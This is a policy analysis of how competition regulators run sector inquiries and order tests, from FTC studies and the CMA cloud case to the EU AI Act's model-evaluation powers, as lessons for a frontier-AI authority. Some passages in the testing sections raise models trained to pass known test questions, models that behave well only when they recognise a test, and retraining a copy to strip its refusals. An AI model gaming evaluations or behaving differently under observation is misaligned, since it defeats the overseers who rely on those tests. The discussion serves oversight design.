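Ferguson's advice to skip section 5 is harder to defend. Going by the page numbers in the FTC staff's summary, that section contains the complaint about hoarding and the remark about learning the "art" of refining models. It also covers contract terms that restricted developers from working with other cloud companies, and the time it might take to move a model to different chips. A reader who skipped it would miss some of the documentary evidence that Ferguson had praised.

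The dispute matters for frontier AI because an authority would be looking for harm that has not happened yet, so it could not do its job by reporting only on past events. But companies already hold much of the evidence about future harm, such as a test in which a model helped with a dangerous task, a forecast of the next model's capabilities, or a plan to release it anyway. An authority can document these without making its own predictions. Ferguson doesn't seem to object to that kind of evidence. In the chatbot order issued under his chairmanship, the FTC defines a negative impact as "any actual or potential adverse effect", so companies have to hand over what they know about harms that might occur.

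An authority could meet most of Ferguson's objection by publishing the company evidence separately from its staff's interpretation and by stating, for each warning, what further evidence would confirm it or rule it out. Commissioners would still disagree about how much evidence is enough to justify a public warning. One who thinks, as Ferguson does, that premature regulation could stifle a new technology will want more evidence than one who thinks waiting could be catastrophic.

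### The companion chatbot study

The FTC announced the chatbot study on 11 September 2025, after news reports about teenagers who had talked to AI companions shortly before dying by suicide. Feiner linked the orders to these reports in *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots' impact*. Commissioner Holyoak, who had pressed for the study, gave as a further reason her concern about reports that employees might have warned the companies they were doing too little to protect young users.

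The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC defines an AI companion as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by giving emotional support, advice or entertainment. This definition seems to cover general-purpose assistants as well as products designed as friends or romantic partners, so the study reaches several frontier developers, though not Anthropic.

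Many of the FTC's questions are about safety testing and the decisions that follow from it. For each product, the company must describe and document:

- how it "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed" the product before release (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave);
- "all Company standards for deployment", along with the main measurements and thresholds it used to decide whether each version met them;
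- every safeguard it "considered or tested prior to deployment", and why it rejected the ones it didn't use;
- "the job title(s) and respective areas of expertise" of whoever approved each version's release;
- "all post-deployment Assessment of Negative Impacts", including how the company detected them;
- "the results of any testing or evaluation of Mitigation Measures" that it considered or tried after release;
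- any research, from any period, that found a possible link between the product and harm, with its methods and findings.

Most of these questions would need little rewriting for an inquiry into frontier AI. The question about rejected safeguards is especially good, because a company can describe what it did to make a model safe without mentioning what it rejected as too expensive or too annoying for users. The FTC also demands all documents about concerns that employees and contractors raised, and it asks about products that a company is still developing. Sworn answers, with the documents attached, would do much to show how often managers had overruled their safety teams.

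The FTC is asking only about tests that companies chose to run. If a company never checked whether its safeguards weaken over a very long conversation, it can truthfully report that it has no results. The FTC would then learn that the company hadn't checked, but not whether the chatbot's safeguards weaken. Even where results exist, each of the seven companies may have measured harm differently. FTC staff evidently expected some of this, since they ask each company to explain what it counts as a chat session.

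The age groups show how the wording of the questions affects what the FTC learns. The FTC wants separate figures for children, teenagers and adults aged 18 to 24, but puts everyone aged 25 or older into one group. In February 2026 two US senators, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), urged it to examine the effect of companions on vulnerable older people as well. They described the case of Mr Wongbandue, who had retired early after a stroke. His last exchanges with an AI companion included repeated assurances that he was talking to a real person, and a fake address where they could meet. The usage figures that the FTC asked for would put a man like him in the same group as a 26-year-old. Staff could still find such cases in the complaints that companies hand over, but only if they thought to look for them.

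By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after sending the orders, the FTC had published no findings. Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving, and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year". The original 45-day deadline had passed eight months earlier. If data was still coming in, the deadline in a 6(b) order is better understood as the start of a process than as the date when the authority has its answers. Ferguson said that a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, so a report in 2027 would be fast by the FTC's standards.

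Some state legislatures acted before the FTC's study could inform them. California's passed a bill on companion chatbots on the day the FTC announced the study. By June 2026, according to MLex, at least seven states had enacted specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors, and families had brought at least 20 wrongful death cases. Ferguson complained, reasonably, that the debate relied mostly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents, and he hoped the study would give Congress and the states better evidence. It may still help those that are undecided, and could lead others to amend their laws.

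Publishing preliminary findings could help legislators sooner. The FTC did this with an earlier study of how companies use personal data to set individual prices. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from that decision too, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study*. An authority that waits for complete evidence before publishing will make fewer mistakes, but in AI it may describe products that no longer exist. Ferguson himself told MLex that the last thing he wanted was a report on an industry that had changed shape since the study began.

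### The personalized pricing inquiry

Ferguson's FTC returned to individual pricing on 28 October 2026 with a new 6(b) study, ordering nine companies to provide detailed information (FTC, 2026). *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) lists them as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the first answers are due around the middle of December.

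The FTC wants to know whether companies charge people different prices for the same thing based on their personal data or loyalty scheme membership. It also wants to know how ride-hailing and delivery companies set each worker's pay. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies must disclose the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use, and that Ferguson described their methods as opaque.

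As in the chatbot study, the FTC is asking companies to describe a complicated automated system in writing. A company can list the data that goes into a pricing algorithm but may still be unable to explain why it quoted one passenger $40 and another $55. To find out, somebody would have to run the algorithm repeatedly for the same trip, changing one detail about the passenger each time. The FTC could ask for the results of any such experiments the companies have already done. For frontier AI, it has used its enforcement powers instead, sending civil investigative demands to two developers the same month (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

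## Long inquiries into whole sectors: what they found, how long they took and what changed

British authorities investigated cloud computing for almost three years, then recommended that the CMA investigate again. The inquiry uncovered facts that would have been very hard to obtain through a voluntary review, but the people who ran it could not make the rest of the CMA follow their recommendation.

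### The UK cloud services investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a market study of cloud services in October 2022 and published interim findings the following April. A year after starting, it referred the market to the CMA for an in-depth investigation, despite opposition from Amazon and Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. The CMA published its provisional findings in January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July. The final report is 637 pages long, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA seeks to enhance competition and customer choice*.

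UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to the CMA's summary of its decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, against 5 to 10% for Google. Microsoft and AWS had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year, partly because providers charged "egress fees" for moving data out and partly because their systems worked differently from one another.

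The evidence on Microsoft's software licences was much harder to get than the market shares, which a good analyst could have estimated. Many businesses run Microsoft products such as Windows Server on computers rented from AWS or Google, which have to buy the licences from Microsoft, their biggest rival. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes paid more for the software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers. It also estimated AWS's and Google's profit margins on services that included the software, and found that customers used some of the products far more on Microsoft's cloud than on the other two.

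None of the three companies could have worked this out alone, since each knows only its own costs and customers. Similarly, several frontier AI developers could each see a similar safeguard fail and think it was a one-off. An authority with all their incident records could spot the pattern.

The investigation also cleared some practices. Cloud companies offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount, and free credits to attract new customers. The CMA examined both and decided that neither was harming competition at the time. Its voluntary review of foundation models, by contrast, had left most of its suspicions unresolved. Being able to drop a suspicion helps both a regulator with limited staff and a company that has done nothing wrong.

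The CMA concluded that AI "is yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics in cloud services". Few customers rented AI chips, most of those who did were AI developers, and AI seldom decided which cloud a business chose. The CMA expected this to change but could not say when. Eight months later, its board called the spread of AI assistants and agents through office software a "pivotal moment for the sector". The board also expected AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving between clouds, one of the barriers the investigation had found. The findings about Microsoft's licences lasted better, and the CMA used them to help justify a new case in 2026.

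### Why the cloud inquiry ended in a recommendation

The CMA could have used its market investigation powers to impose remedies, as the law firm Travers Smith points out in *Cloud services*. The independent group that ran the inquiry instead recommended that the CMA's board give priority to investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have "strategic market status" in cloud services. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, when the inquiry was nearly finished, the CMA can give this status to a company with entrenched power in a digital activity and then write conduct rules for it.

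The group had sensible reasons for its recommendation. Rules about how two clouds should connect are hard to get right the first time, and the new law lets the CMA monitor and adjust them. The CMA could also keep them in line with European rules. The group called its recommendation the "only effective remedy" that could deal with all the harm it had found, but admitted it could not be sure the board would act.

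The board decided not to open the two cloud investigations, and the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, explains why. AWS and Microsoft had offered to give UK customers who switch at least 180 days to move their data out free of charge, up from 90 and 60 days. They also agreed to lower the fees for using several clouds at once, connect their data centres directly, and tell the CMA how many customers use the new arrangements. The board thought these changes would help customers sooner than a formal investigation would, and it kept the option of opening one later.

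The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called the decision "a surprise move" and asked whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers. The companies had offered least on the most serious finding, which concerned Microsoft's licences. The CMA had seen no material progress on those, so in May it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that market, and it has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Any binding rule on licences will come more than four years after Ofcom began its study.

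The voluntary steps have had some effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*, reports that by October 2026 both companies had connected their data centres to Google's and dropped the fees for customers who leave. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to move systems between clouds and manage logins across them, and it will check again in spring 2027. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that ending the fees has done little for competition. They may be right, because a free transfer doesn't help a customer who would have to rebuild its software to move. A better measure of the steps' effect would be whether more than 1% of customers now switch each year.

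The European Commission has meanwhile decided to bring Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's special rules for the largest platforms, and has given the companies six months to comply, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks*. The CMA's board had put off a similar step.

An AI authority that can only investigate and publish would depend on other bodies in the same way. At a minimum, the law could require whoever receives its recommendations to reply publicly by a deadline. The CMA's board published its reasons, so anyone can compare them with the inquiry's findings and judge which argument is better.

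### The EU's pharmaceutical inquiry

The European Commission's inquiry into medicines got results faster, though the fines took years. The Commission wanted to know why fewer new drugs were reaching patients and why cheap generic copies often arrived late after a patent had expired. It began on 15 January 2008 with unannounced inspections at several drug companies that it did not suspect of any particular infringement. It explained the surprise visits by saying that companies treat information about patents, lawsuits and settlements as highly confidential and could easily hide or destroy it. An AI authority could justify unannounced inspections in the same way, by arguing that developers keep the results of failed safety tests confidential and could easily hide or destroy them.

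The Commission also sent questions to 43 makers of original medicines and 27 makers of generics, and examined 219 substances sold between 2000 and 2007. It published preliminary findings in November 2008 and its *Pharmaceutical Sector Inquiry: Final Report* in July 2009. On average, generics reached the market more than seven months after the original medicine lost its protection. In the sample, they saved health systems and patients about €15 billion, and the Commission estimated that immediate entry would have saved another €3 billion.

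The inquiry's most valuable evidence concerned private contracts. Companies had settled more than 200 patent disputes, and some settlements restricted when the generic company could start selling. In a number of these, the original maker also paid the generic company, with direct payments totalling more than €200 million. Patients and health ministers had no way of knowing that a cheaper medicine was late because two companies had agreed to delay it.

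The Commission could not show how much of the seven-month delay came from such conduct. Drug companies blamed the delay on slow pricing and approval decisions, and the Commission accepted that regulation was partly responsible. An inquiry into frontier AI would face a similar difficulty if it found, say, that developers with smaller safety teams had more incidents. Those developers might also have riskier products or be better at recording what goes wrong.

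Several enforcement cases followed. On the day of the final report, the Commission opened a case against the French company Servier and a group of generic manufacturers, and in 2014 it fined them about €428 million. In 2013 the Commission fined the Danish company Lundbeck €94 million and several generic companies another €52 million. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the Lundbeck decision in 2021, thirteen years after the inquiry began. But the inquiry was not the only cause of that case, because the Danish competition authority had told the Commission about Lundbeck's agreements in 2003.

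Drug companies changed their behaviour well before the first fine. After the inquiry, the Commission kept asking them for copies of new settlements and reported on these each year. About a fifth of the settlements in the original inquiry were potentially problematic, meaning that they limited generic entry and gave the generic company a payment or other benefit. By 2010 the share had fallen to 3%. The companies knew that the Commission was reading their contracts and preparing cases, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the published findings and how much from fear of fines. Repeating one well-chosen request every year took few resources and seems to have worked.

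### Australia's five years of reports

In February 2020 the Australian government directed the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) to study digital platforms for five years and report every six months. The ACCC produced ten reports, including ones on messaging, app stores, online marketplaces, social media and companies that trade in personal data. It could use compulsory powers throughout, without a new direction for each subject.

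The ACCC could also return to a market and see what had changed. It looked at online search in 2021 and again in 2024, when companies were adding generative AI to their search engines. In 2024 it found that Google still handled well over 90% of searches in Australia and that the effect of AI on competition was uncertain. A single study in either year could not have compared the market before and after companies began adding generative AI.

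In its final report, published in June 2025, the ACCC included generative AI among the technologies it recommended monitoring further. It was concerned that large platforms could use their hold on cloud computing, data and popular products to favour their own AI services. The CMA and the French authority had raised similar concerns a year earlier, and the ACCC was better at following a market over time than at giving early warning.

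The government was slow to act. The ACCC's fifth report, in 2022, proposed new competition rules for the largest platforms. The government agreed in principle in 2023 and consulted on a design in December 2024, but had not legislated by the time the inquiry ended. It moved faster on fraud, where the ACCC had recommended duties for platforms, and Parliament passed a law against scams in February 2025.

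For frontier AI, this design would let an authority ask every developer the same core questions twice a year and use the rest of each report for something new. It could learn, for example, whether the time between finishing a model and releasing it was getting shorter. But the questions could become routine, and companies could learn to write routine answers. The ACCC partly avoided this by changing subject every six months, but as a result it rarely had more than two measurements of anything.

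### How well the evaluations measure success

Many evaluations estimate how much money an inquiry saved consumers. The CMA publishes an estimate for its own work every year and aims to save consumers at least ten pounds for each pound it costs to run. Most of the figures are forecasts that its staff make when they decide on a remedy, using assumptions about how far prices will fall. They are useful for checking that a budget is roughly worth it, but they can't show whether the remedy worked.

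The cloud decision contains an even looser estimate. The CMA calculated that if prices were on average 5% above those of a well-functioning market, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. It offered this as an illustration and did not find that prices were 5% too high. People who quote such a figure can easily mistake it for a finding.

The CMA's review of the break-up of BAA, which owned most of the largest British airports, is a more serious attempt. In 2009, after a two-year market investigation, the CMA's predecessor ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports. BAA challenged the order in court and did not sell Stansted until 2013. In *BAA airports: Evaluation of the Competition Commission's 2009 market investigation remedies* (2016), the CMA estimated that the sales would benefit passengers by about £870 million by 2020. It looked at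 how traffic, service and investment had changed under the airports' new owners. But the economy was recovering from a deep recession and airlines were changing their routes, so the CMA, which was evaluating its own predecessor's decision, had to judge how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*, published in September 2024, judged the Commission's procedural rules by standard criteria such as effectiveness, efficiency and relevance. It relied heavily on consultation and on the Commission's own record of cases, and concluded that the rules had broadly achieved their aims. Sector inquiries are a small part of those rules, so an evaluation of the whole system cannot isolate what they contributed or show how many of the later cases the Commission would have brought without them.

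International surveys cover more countries in less depth. The International Competition Network, a forum of competition authorities, questioned its members for its *Market Studies Project Report* (2009), and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew on authorities' experience for its *Market Studies Guide for Competition Authorities* (2018). Both explain well how authorities choose markets and gather evidence, but they are weaker on results because authorities describing their own studies have an incentive to report the successful ones. Authorities can also score well on a common measure, the number of recommendations a government accepted, by recommending what the government already wanted to do.

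These evaluations mostly cover what happened after an inquiry and contain little about whether it revealed anything new. An AI authority could test this with little effort by asking officials and outside experts to write down their best guesses before an inquiry starts, such as how many serious incidents each developer has had, and comparing those guesses with the findings. If the guesses were about right, the inquiry revealed little new information.

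### Durations against the pace of AI

The table gives the time from launch to the first published findings for the inquiries covered so far. For the longer inquiries, these are interim or provisional findings, because a government could already begin to act on them.

| Inquiry | Launch | First published findings | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA review of foundation models | 4 May 2023 | 18 September 2023 | 137 |
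| French inquiry into generative AI | 8 February 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 141 |
| FTC study of surveillance pricing | 23 July 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 178 |
| Ofcom market study of cloud services | 6 October 2022 | 5 April 2023 | 181 |
| Australian inquiry into digital platforms | February 2020 | October 2020 | About 255 |
| CMA market study of private dentistry | March 2026 | 26 November 2026 | About 255 |
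| EU inquiry into pharmaceuticals | 15 January 2008 | 28 November 2008 | 318 |
| FTC study of AI partnerships | 25 January 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 358 |
| CMA market investigation of cloud services | 5 October 2023 | 28 January 2025 | 481 |
| FTC study of companion chatbots | 11 September 2025 | None by 5 December 2026 | 450 so far |
| FTC study of personalized pricing | 28 October 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | 38 so far |

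The two fastest inquiries relied largely on consultation and public sources, but compulsory powers don't explain all of the difference in speed. The FTC used compulsory orders in its surveillance pricing inquiry and still published early results in 178 days, because it was willing to publish before it had finished. The CMA's cloud investigation took longest, partly because its findings could have led straight to binding remedies, which gave the companies good reason to contest each one. Its provisional findings came 845 days after the start of Ofcom's study.

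Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, give some idea of how far models can advance in that time. The institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them unaided. In April 2026 a model compromised its small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on that network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

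About eight months passed between the two results. If an authority had responded to the first by opening an inquiry into AI and hacking, and had moved as quickly as the four fastest inquiries in the table, it would have published something before the second. At the pace of the FTC's partnerships study, it would publish around April 2027, and at the pace of the cloud investigation, around August 2027.

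The comparison covers only one ability, and the institute ran the December tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A setup error had also given the models extra access at the start. The gap between two results doesn't establish a steady rate that would apply to other areas, such as biology. Still, the jump from a model that never succeeded to one that always did suggests that an authority cannot count on a long warning period.

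Some findings are still relevant at the end of a long inquiry. Microsoft's licensing practices were still an issue years after Ofcom first looked at cloud services. An AI authority might therefore use long inquiries to study how companies make decisions, and rely on testing or short, repeated questions to find out what the latest models can do.

### The UK's plan for a single market review

The British government expects the single review it proposed in January 2026 to take 18 to 24 months in most cases, and wants a legal limit of 24 months, according to Hogan Lovells' *Going for growth*. Conventus Law's *UK government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* explains that the CMA would have up to six months to publish either a final report or a provisional decision that something in the market was having an adverse effect. If the CMA met the six-month deadline, it would publish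 its provisional findings about as quickly as Ofcom did on cloud services.

The UK government argues that three years is a long time to keep a whole market under scrutiny, and that moving from one phase to the next can feel disjointed. With a single review, the CMA could fit the process to the problem. The consumer group Which? sees clearer benefits in this part of the reforms than in the rest, but asks in *DBT's consultation on refining our competition regime* how the government would handle the risks of having only one phase. One risk is that nobody takes a fresh look at the evidence. At present, a second group examines it before the CMA can impose anything, and may conclude that the first group was wrong.

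It isn't clear how much time the reform would have saved on cloud services. The CMA's investigation alone took 665 days, or almost 22 months, so any saving would have had to come from Ofcom's year of work. But Ofcom is a separate regulator, and under the proposals such regulators could still refer markets to the CMA, which would choose whether to take them on. A similar case might still go through two authorities, one after the other.

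Lawyers disagree about the proposed legal test. The CMA can currently impose remedies after a market investigation only if it finds an adverse effect on competition. The government suggested using an adverse effect on consumers instead. Cleary Gottlieb called this an unwarranted expansion of the CMA's power, and suggested letting the CMA open a review under the consumer test but impose remedies only if it found harm to competition. Linklaters expected little practical difference, although it thought the new test might cover problems of fairness and trust. For AI, a consumer test would probably cover a chatbot that harms its users. It would fit much less well if someone used a model to attack a hospital, because the patients aren't the developer's customers.

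The most disputed change is the government's proposal to transfer final decisions in market investigations from independent groups, drawn from a panel of outside experts, to committees of CMA board members and experts from outside its staff. The government argues that the CMA's leaders answer to Parliament for the authority's performance but are legally barred from some of its most important decisions. The law firm A&O Shearman accepts in *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* that this is odd, but argues that the panel is also an important check. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports concerns that board members may lack the time to master the detail, and that political considerations could influence their decisions, or appear to.

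Supporters and critics of the panel can both cite the cloud case. An independent group spent almost two years on the evidence and recommended two investigations, which a board that had not run the inquiry declined to open. A committee of the board might have recommended only what the board was willing to do. That would have avoided an embarrassing contradiction, but the public might never have learned that the people who knew the evidence best wanted stronger action. An AI authority would face the same choice between an independent panel and a board committee, probably under heavier political pressure, since governments often want both safe models and a thriving AI industry.

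One speaker raised a more basic objection to faster reviews in a House of Lords debate on 14 May (Parallel Parliament, *King's Speech Debate*, 2026). The speaker said that high prices and barriers to entry do not necessarily mean that a market is working badly, and can even mean the opposite. A shorter review leaves less time to establish which is true of a particular market.

The government would also make the CMA review each future remedy at least once every ten years and consider giving remedies an expiry date. A review every ten years may be enough for airports, but a rule about frontier AI could be out of date within a year.

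The reform is not yet law. The government included a Competition Reform Bill in its legislative programme on 13 May 2026, and its summary of the bill kept the single review and the new decision-making model. After Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer, Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham's premiership* still described the changes as planned. Osborne Clarke reported that several proposals, including faster market reviews, had drawn highly critical responses. At the end of October, the government said it was still analysing those responses.

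## Tests and inspections that an authority can order

All the inquiries described so far relied on what companies, or their rivals and customers, already knew or could work out from their records. That isn't enough for frontier AI, because nobody has a complete list of what a large model can do. As in the FTC's chatbot study, a developer can only hand over the results of tests that somebody has run. Staff test a model for the abilities and failures they think of, and then the company releases it to people who try other things. A model might be able to find a serious flaw in hospital software without anyone at the company having asked it to look.

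An authority can learn more by making a company produce new evidence. Under a 2024 British law, the CMA can order a company to run a test. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself test a model or appoint outside experts to do it. Both powers are so new that anyone judging them has to rely mostly on the legal texts.

### The British power to order a test

The CMA gives companies strategic market status under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Section 69 lets the CMA require a company to "obtain or generate" information, and to collect or keep information that it otherwise wouldn't. To get that information, the CMA can order a "specified demonstration or test" or make the company change how it treats some or all of its users.

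The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*, published in December 2024, gives examples of what the CMA could ask a company to do: demonstrate how an algorithm works, run field trials of it and report the results, or show how its code has changed between versions. The CMA could also have a company present choices to users differently to see what effect this has. The FTC can only ask ride-hailing companies for the results of fare experiments they have already done, but the CMA could order a company to run new ones.

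The information must be relevant to the CMA's digital markets work, but the company doesn't need to have strategic market status, so the CMA can also send notices to rivals, customers and suppliers. In principle, it could order an AI developer that competes with Google's search engine to run a test, as long as the test helped to answer a question about digital markets. It could not use the power to find out whether the developer's model would help someone make a biological weapon.

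Before ordering a test, the CMA considers how valuable the evidence would be, whether the test is feasible and whether the cost is proportionate. Feasibility partly depends on whether the company already has the staff and systems to run tests reliably. This is a reasonable factor, but an AI authority that gave it too much weight would require less testing from developers that had never built the capacity to do it.

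The CMA also expects to send the company a draft of the order first, so that the two can discuss it. Engineers who know a system well can point out mistakes in a test's design. But a developer that knew the exact questions in advance could train its AI model to pass, so an AI authority would do better to discuss the method and keep the questions secret.

The power to change how a company treats its users would need even more care. Changing the order of search results for half of a search engine's users for a week would probably do little harm, but somebody could get hurt if a chatbot company switches off a safeguard for half its users. An AI authority should normally run that kind of test on a copy of the model that the public can't reach.

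### Who runs the test and who watches

The company runs the test, and the CMA can't insist on watching from the start. Section 71 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, in force since 1 January 2025, lets the CMA supervise a test, in person or remotely, only after it concludes that a company has failed to comply with an order or to help an appointed expert. The power covers companies with strategic market status and those under investigation for breaking the rules that come with it.

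The supervision power doesn't extend to premises, equipment or people outside the UK, although it covers information and services provided from abroad. Most leading AI developers have their main offices in the US. The CMA could perhaps watch a test over a remote connection, but it could not require access to an engineer in San Francisco who knew why the test had gone wrong.

Two other provisions make it harder for a company to run a test carelessly. First, the CMA can require a company with strategic market status to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies. If the manager fails without a reasonable excuse to prevent certain breaches, the CMA can penalise the manager personally, as well as the company. Second, the CMA can appoint a "skilled person" to write a report, and can make the company pay. Alternatively, the company appoints the expert, subject to the CMA's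 approval of the choice and the terms. The company must give the expert any access reasonably needed for the report, including to staff and equipment in the UK.

Inspections need more justification than tests do. CMA officers can enter business premises after giving two working days' notice, and sometimes without notice. With a warrant, they can search, demand passwords and encryption keys, and operate equipment they find there to produce information, which might include running a model. But the CMA can use these powers only when it is investigating a possible breach of rules it has already imposed on a company. The European Commission did not need to suspect such a breach when it inspected drug companies in 2008.

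### No known use, and a plan to extend the power

The CMA does not appear to have announced any use of its power to order tests. Section 69 doesn't require it to publish its orders, so it may have used the power privately. Companies may also have agreed to run tests to avoid an order. By June 2026 the CMA had given strategic market status to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms and to Google for search and search advertising. None of these designations is for developing AI models.

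The rules for Google's search engine show that an authority may choose not to rely on test results even where it can order tests. A publishers' representative complained in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* that the CMA would judge Google's compliance by its processes and not by how it ranked websites. The CMA may have had good reason, since the correct ranking is hard to determine. For AI safety, looking only at processes would be risky. A developer can follow a careful procedure and still release a model that helps people break into computers, and testing the model would reveal this more directly than reviewing the procedure.

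In January 2026, the UK government proposed extending the power to the CMA's competition and consumer work. It argued that written answers sometimes don't show how an algorithm works, and that the CMA may need several rounds of questions to find out, which wastes time for both sides. The CMA would be able to make companies produce simulated results, change how they present services, and run tests while its experts watched. The extension would presumably cover market inquiries, because the government named the Enterprise Act among the laws under which the CMA can now demand only documents and information.

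The CMA welcomed the extension in its response to the proposal, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, but said it shouldn't be limited to algorithms, since the existing power isn't. Cleary Gottlieb opposed the extension as "disproportionately intrusive". Amazon had already called the existing power "unprecedented" when the CMA consulted on its guidance.

The critics have a point about ordinary competition cases, where a retailer that has done nothing wrong might have to change its website for an experiment. The case for ordering tests is stronger for frontier AI because the possible harm is greater and a regulator can learn less from documents. A government would still have to limit the cost to the company and the risk to its users.

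The government left the power out of its May summary of the bill to reform the UK's market inquiries. Norton Rose Fulbright thought the government had not necessarily dropped the idea, because the bill was likely to follow the consultation closely.

### How the European Commission would evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act is closer to what a frontier AI authority would need, because it covers the model itself. The Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", roughly what the CMA calls foundation models, and puts extra duties on the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

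The process starts in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against model providers. After consulting a board of national representatives, the office may evaluate a model for two reasons. The first is to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, when its answers to requests for information are not enough. The second is to investigate systemic risks across the EU from one of the most capable models, for instance after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An investigation of systemic risk doesn't require a suspected breach, so in this respect it resembles a market inquiry. Before asking for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its own tests and safeguards.

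The Commission then adopts a decision specifying what access the provider must give, how and by when. It can also set minimum technical standards, including how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. These standards matter because an evaluator who needs 100,000 answers can't do much with access to a few hundred a day. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation.

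The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can ask for several kinds, which are useful for different things:

- Through a programming interface, evaluators can send a model large numbers of questions and record the answers, much as a business customer can.
- Internal access might let them use versions and tools that the company keeps for its own staff.
- With the source code, they could check how the company built the model and the software around it.
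- The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. With these, evaluators could retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests, and see what it can do without that safeguard.
- Access to the computers that host the model would help them to check that they are testing the same system that customers use.
- They may also inspect and change the system's internal state while using it. This could help them find out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

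The Commission can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and more. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what evaluators do, as far as needed to keep the evaluation reliable and confidential. The provider then can't collect the test questions and train its next model on them. But companies also use logs to detect theft, and without them an intruder who stole an evaluator's login might be harder to spot. The Commission and the provider would need another way to keep a secure record.

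It isn't clear how far the Commission can evaluate models that a company uses only internally, because the Act's duties mostly concern models placed on the EU market. The Act does let the Commission stop a provider from making a model available, which suggests that it can sometimes act before release. The uncertainty about internal models is a large gap if the greatest risks come from them.

### Who does the testing, and how the provider can object

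The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts. It may advertise for experts, pick them from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire them through public procurement. A standing list would probably save the most time, since the Commission would not have to advertise whenever a worrying model appeared.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI company. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security.

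A provider can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may remove an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information. It may also do so if the provider can "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This high standard should make it difficult for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging the experts.

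The regulation doesn't specify which tests to run, what counts as a pass or how long an evaluation may take. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish the results. Leaving the tests open is wise, because a list written in 2026 would soon be out of date. Not requiring publication is harder to justify. The Commission would have to keep dangerous details secret, but it could safely report that it had evaluated a model and whether it had found a serious problem.

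Most of the provider's protections come later, if the Commission is considering a fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider can usually see the full file, on condition that they don't pass it on.

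During the evaluation, the provider can ask for more time and object to the experts, and the Commission must keep its demands appropriate to the purpose. Companies in Britain normally see a draft of the test, but the regulation doesn't entitle the provider to see one.

The Commission can order interim measures without waiting for formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. It still needs evidence that appears to show a breach of the Act, so it might not be able to order these measures for a dangerous model whose provider had broken no rule. Article 93 partly covers that case by letting the Commission ask a provider to reduce the risk when an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concerns.

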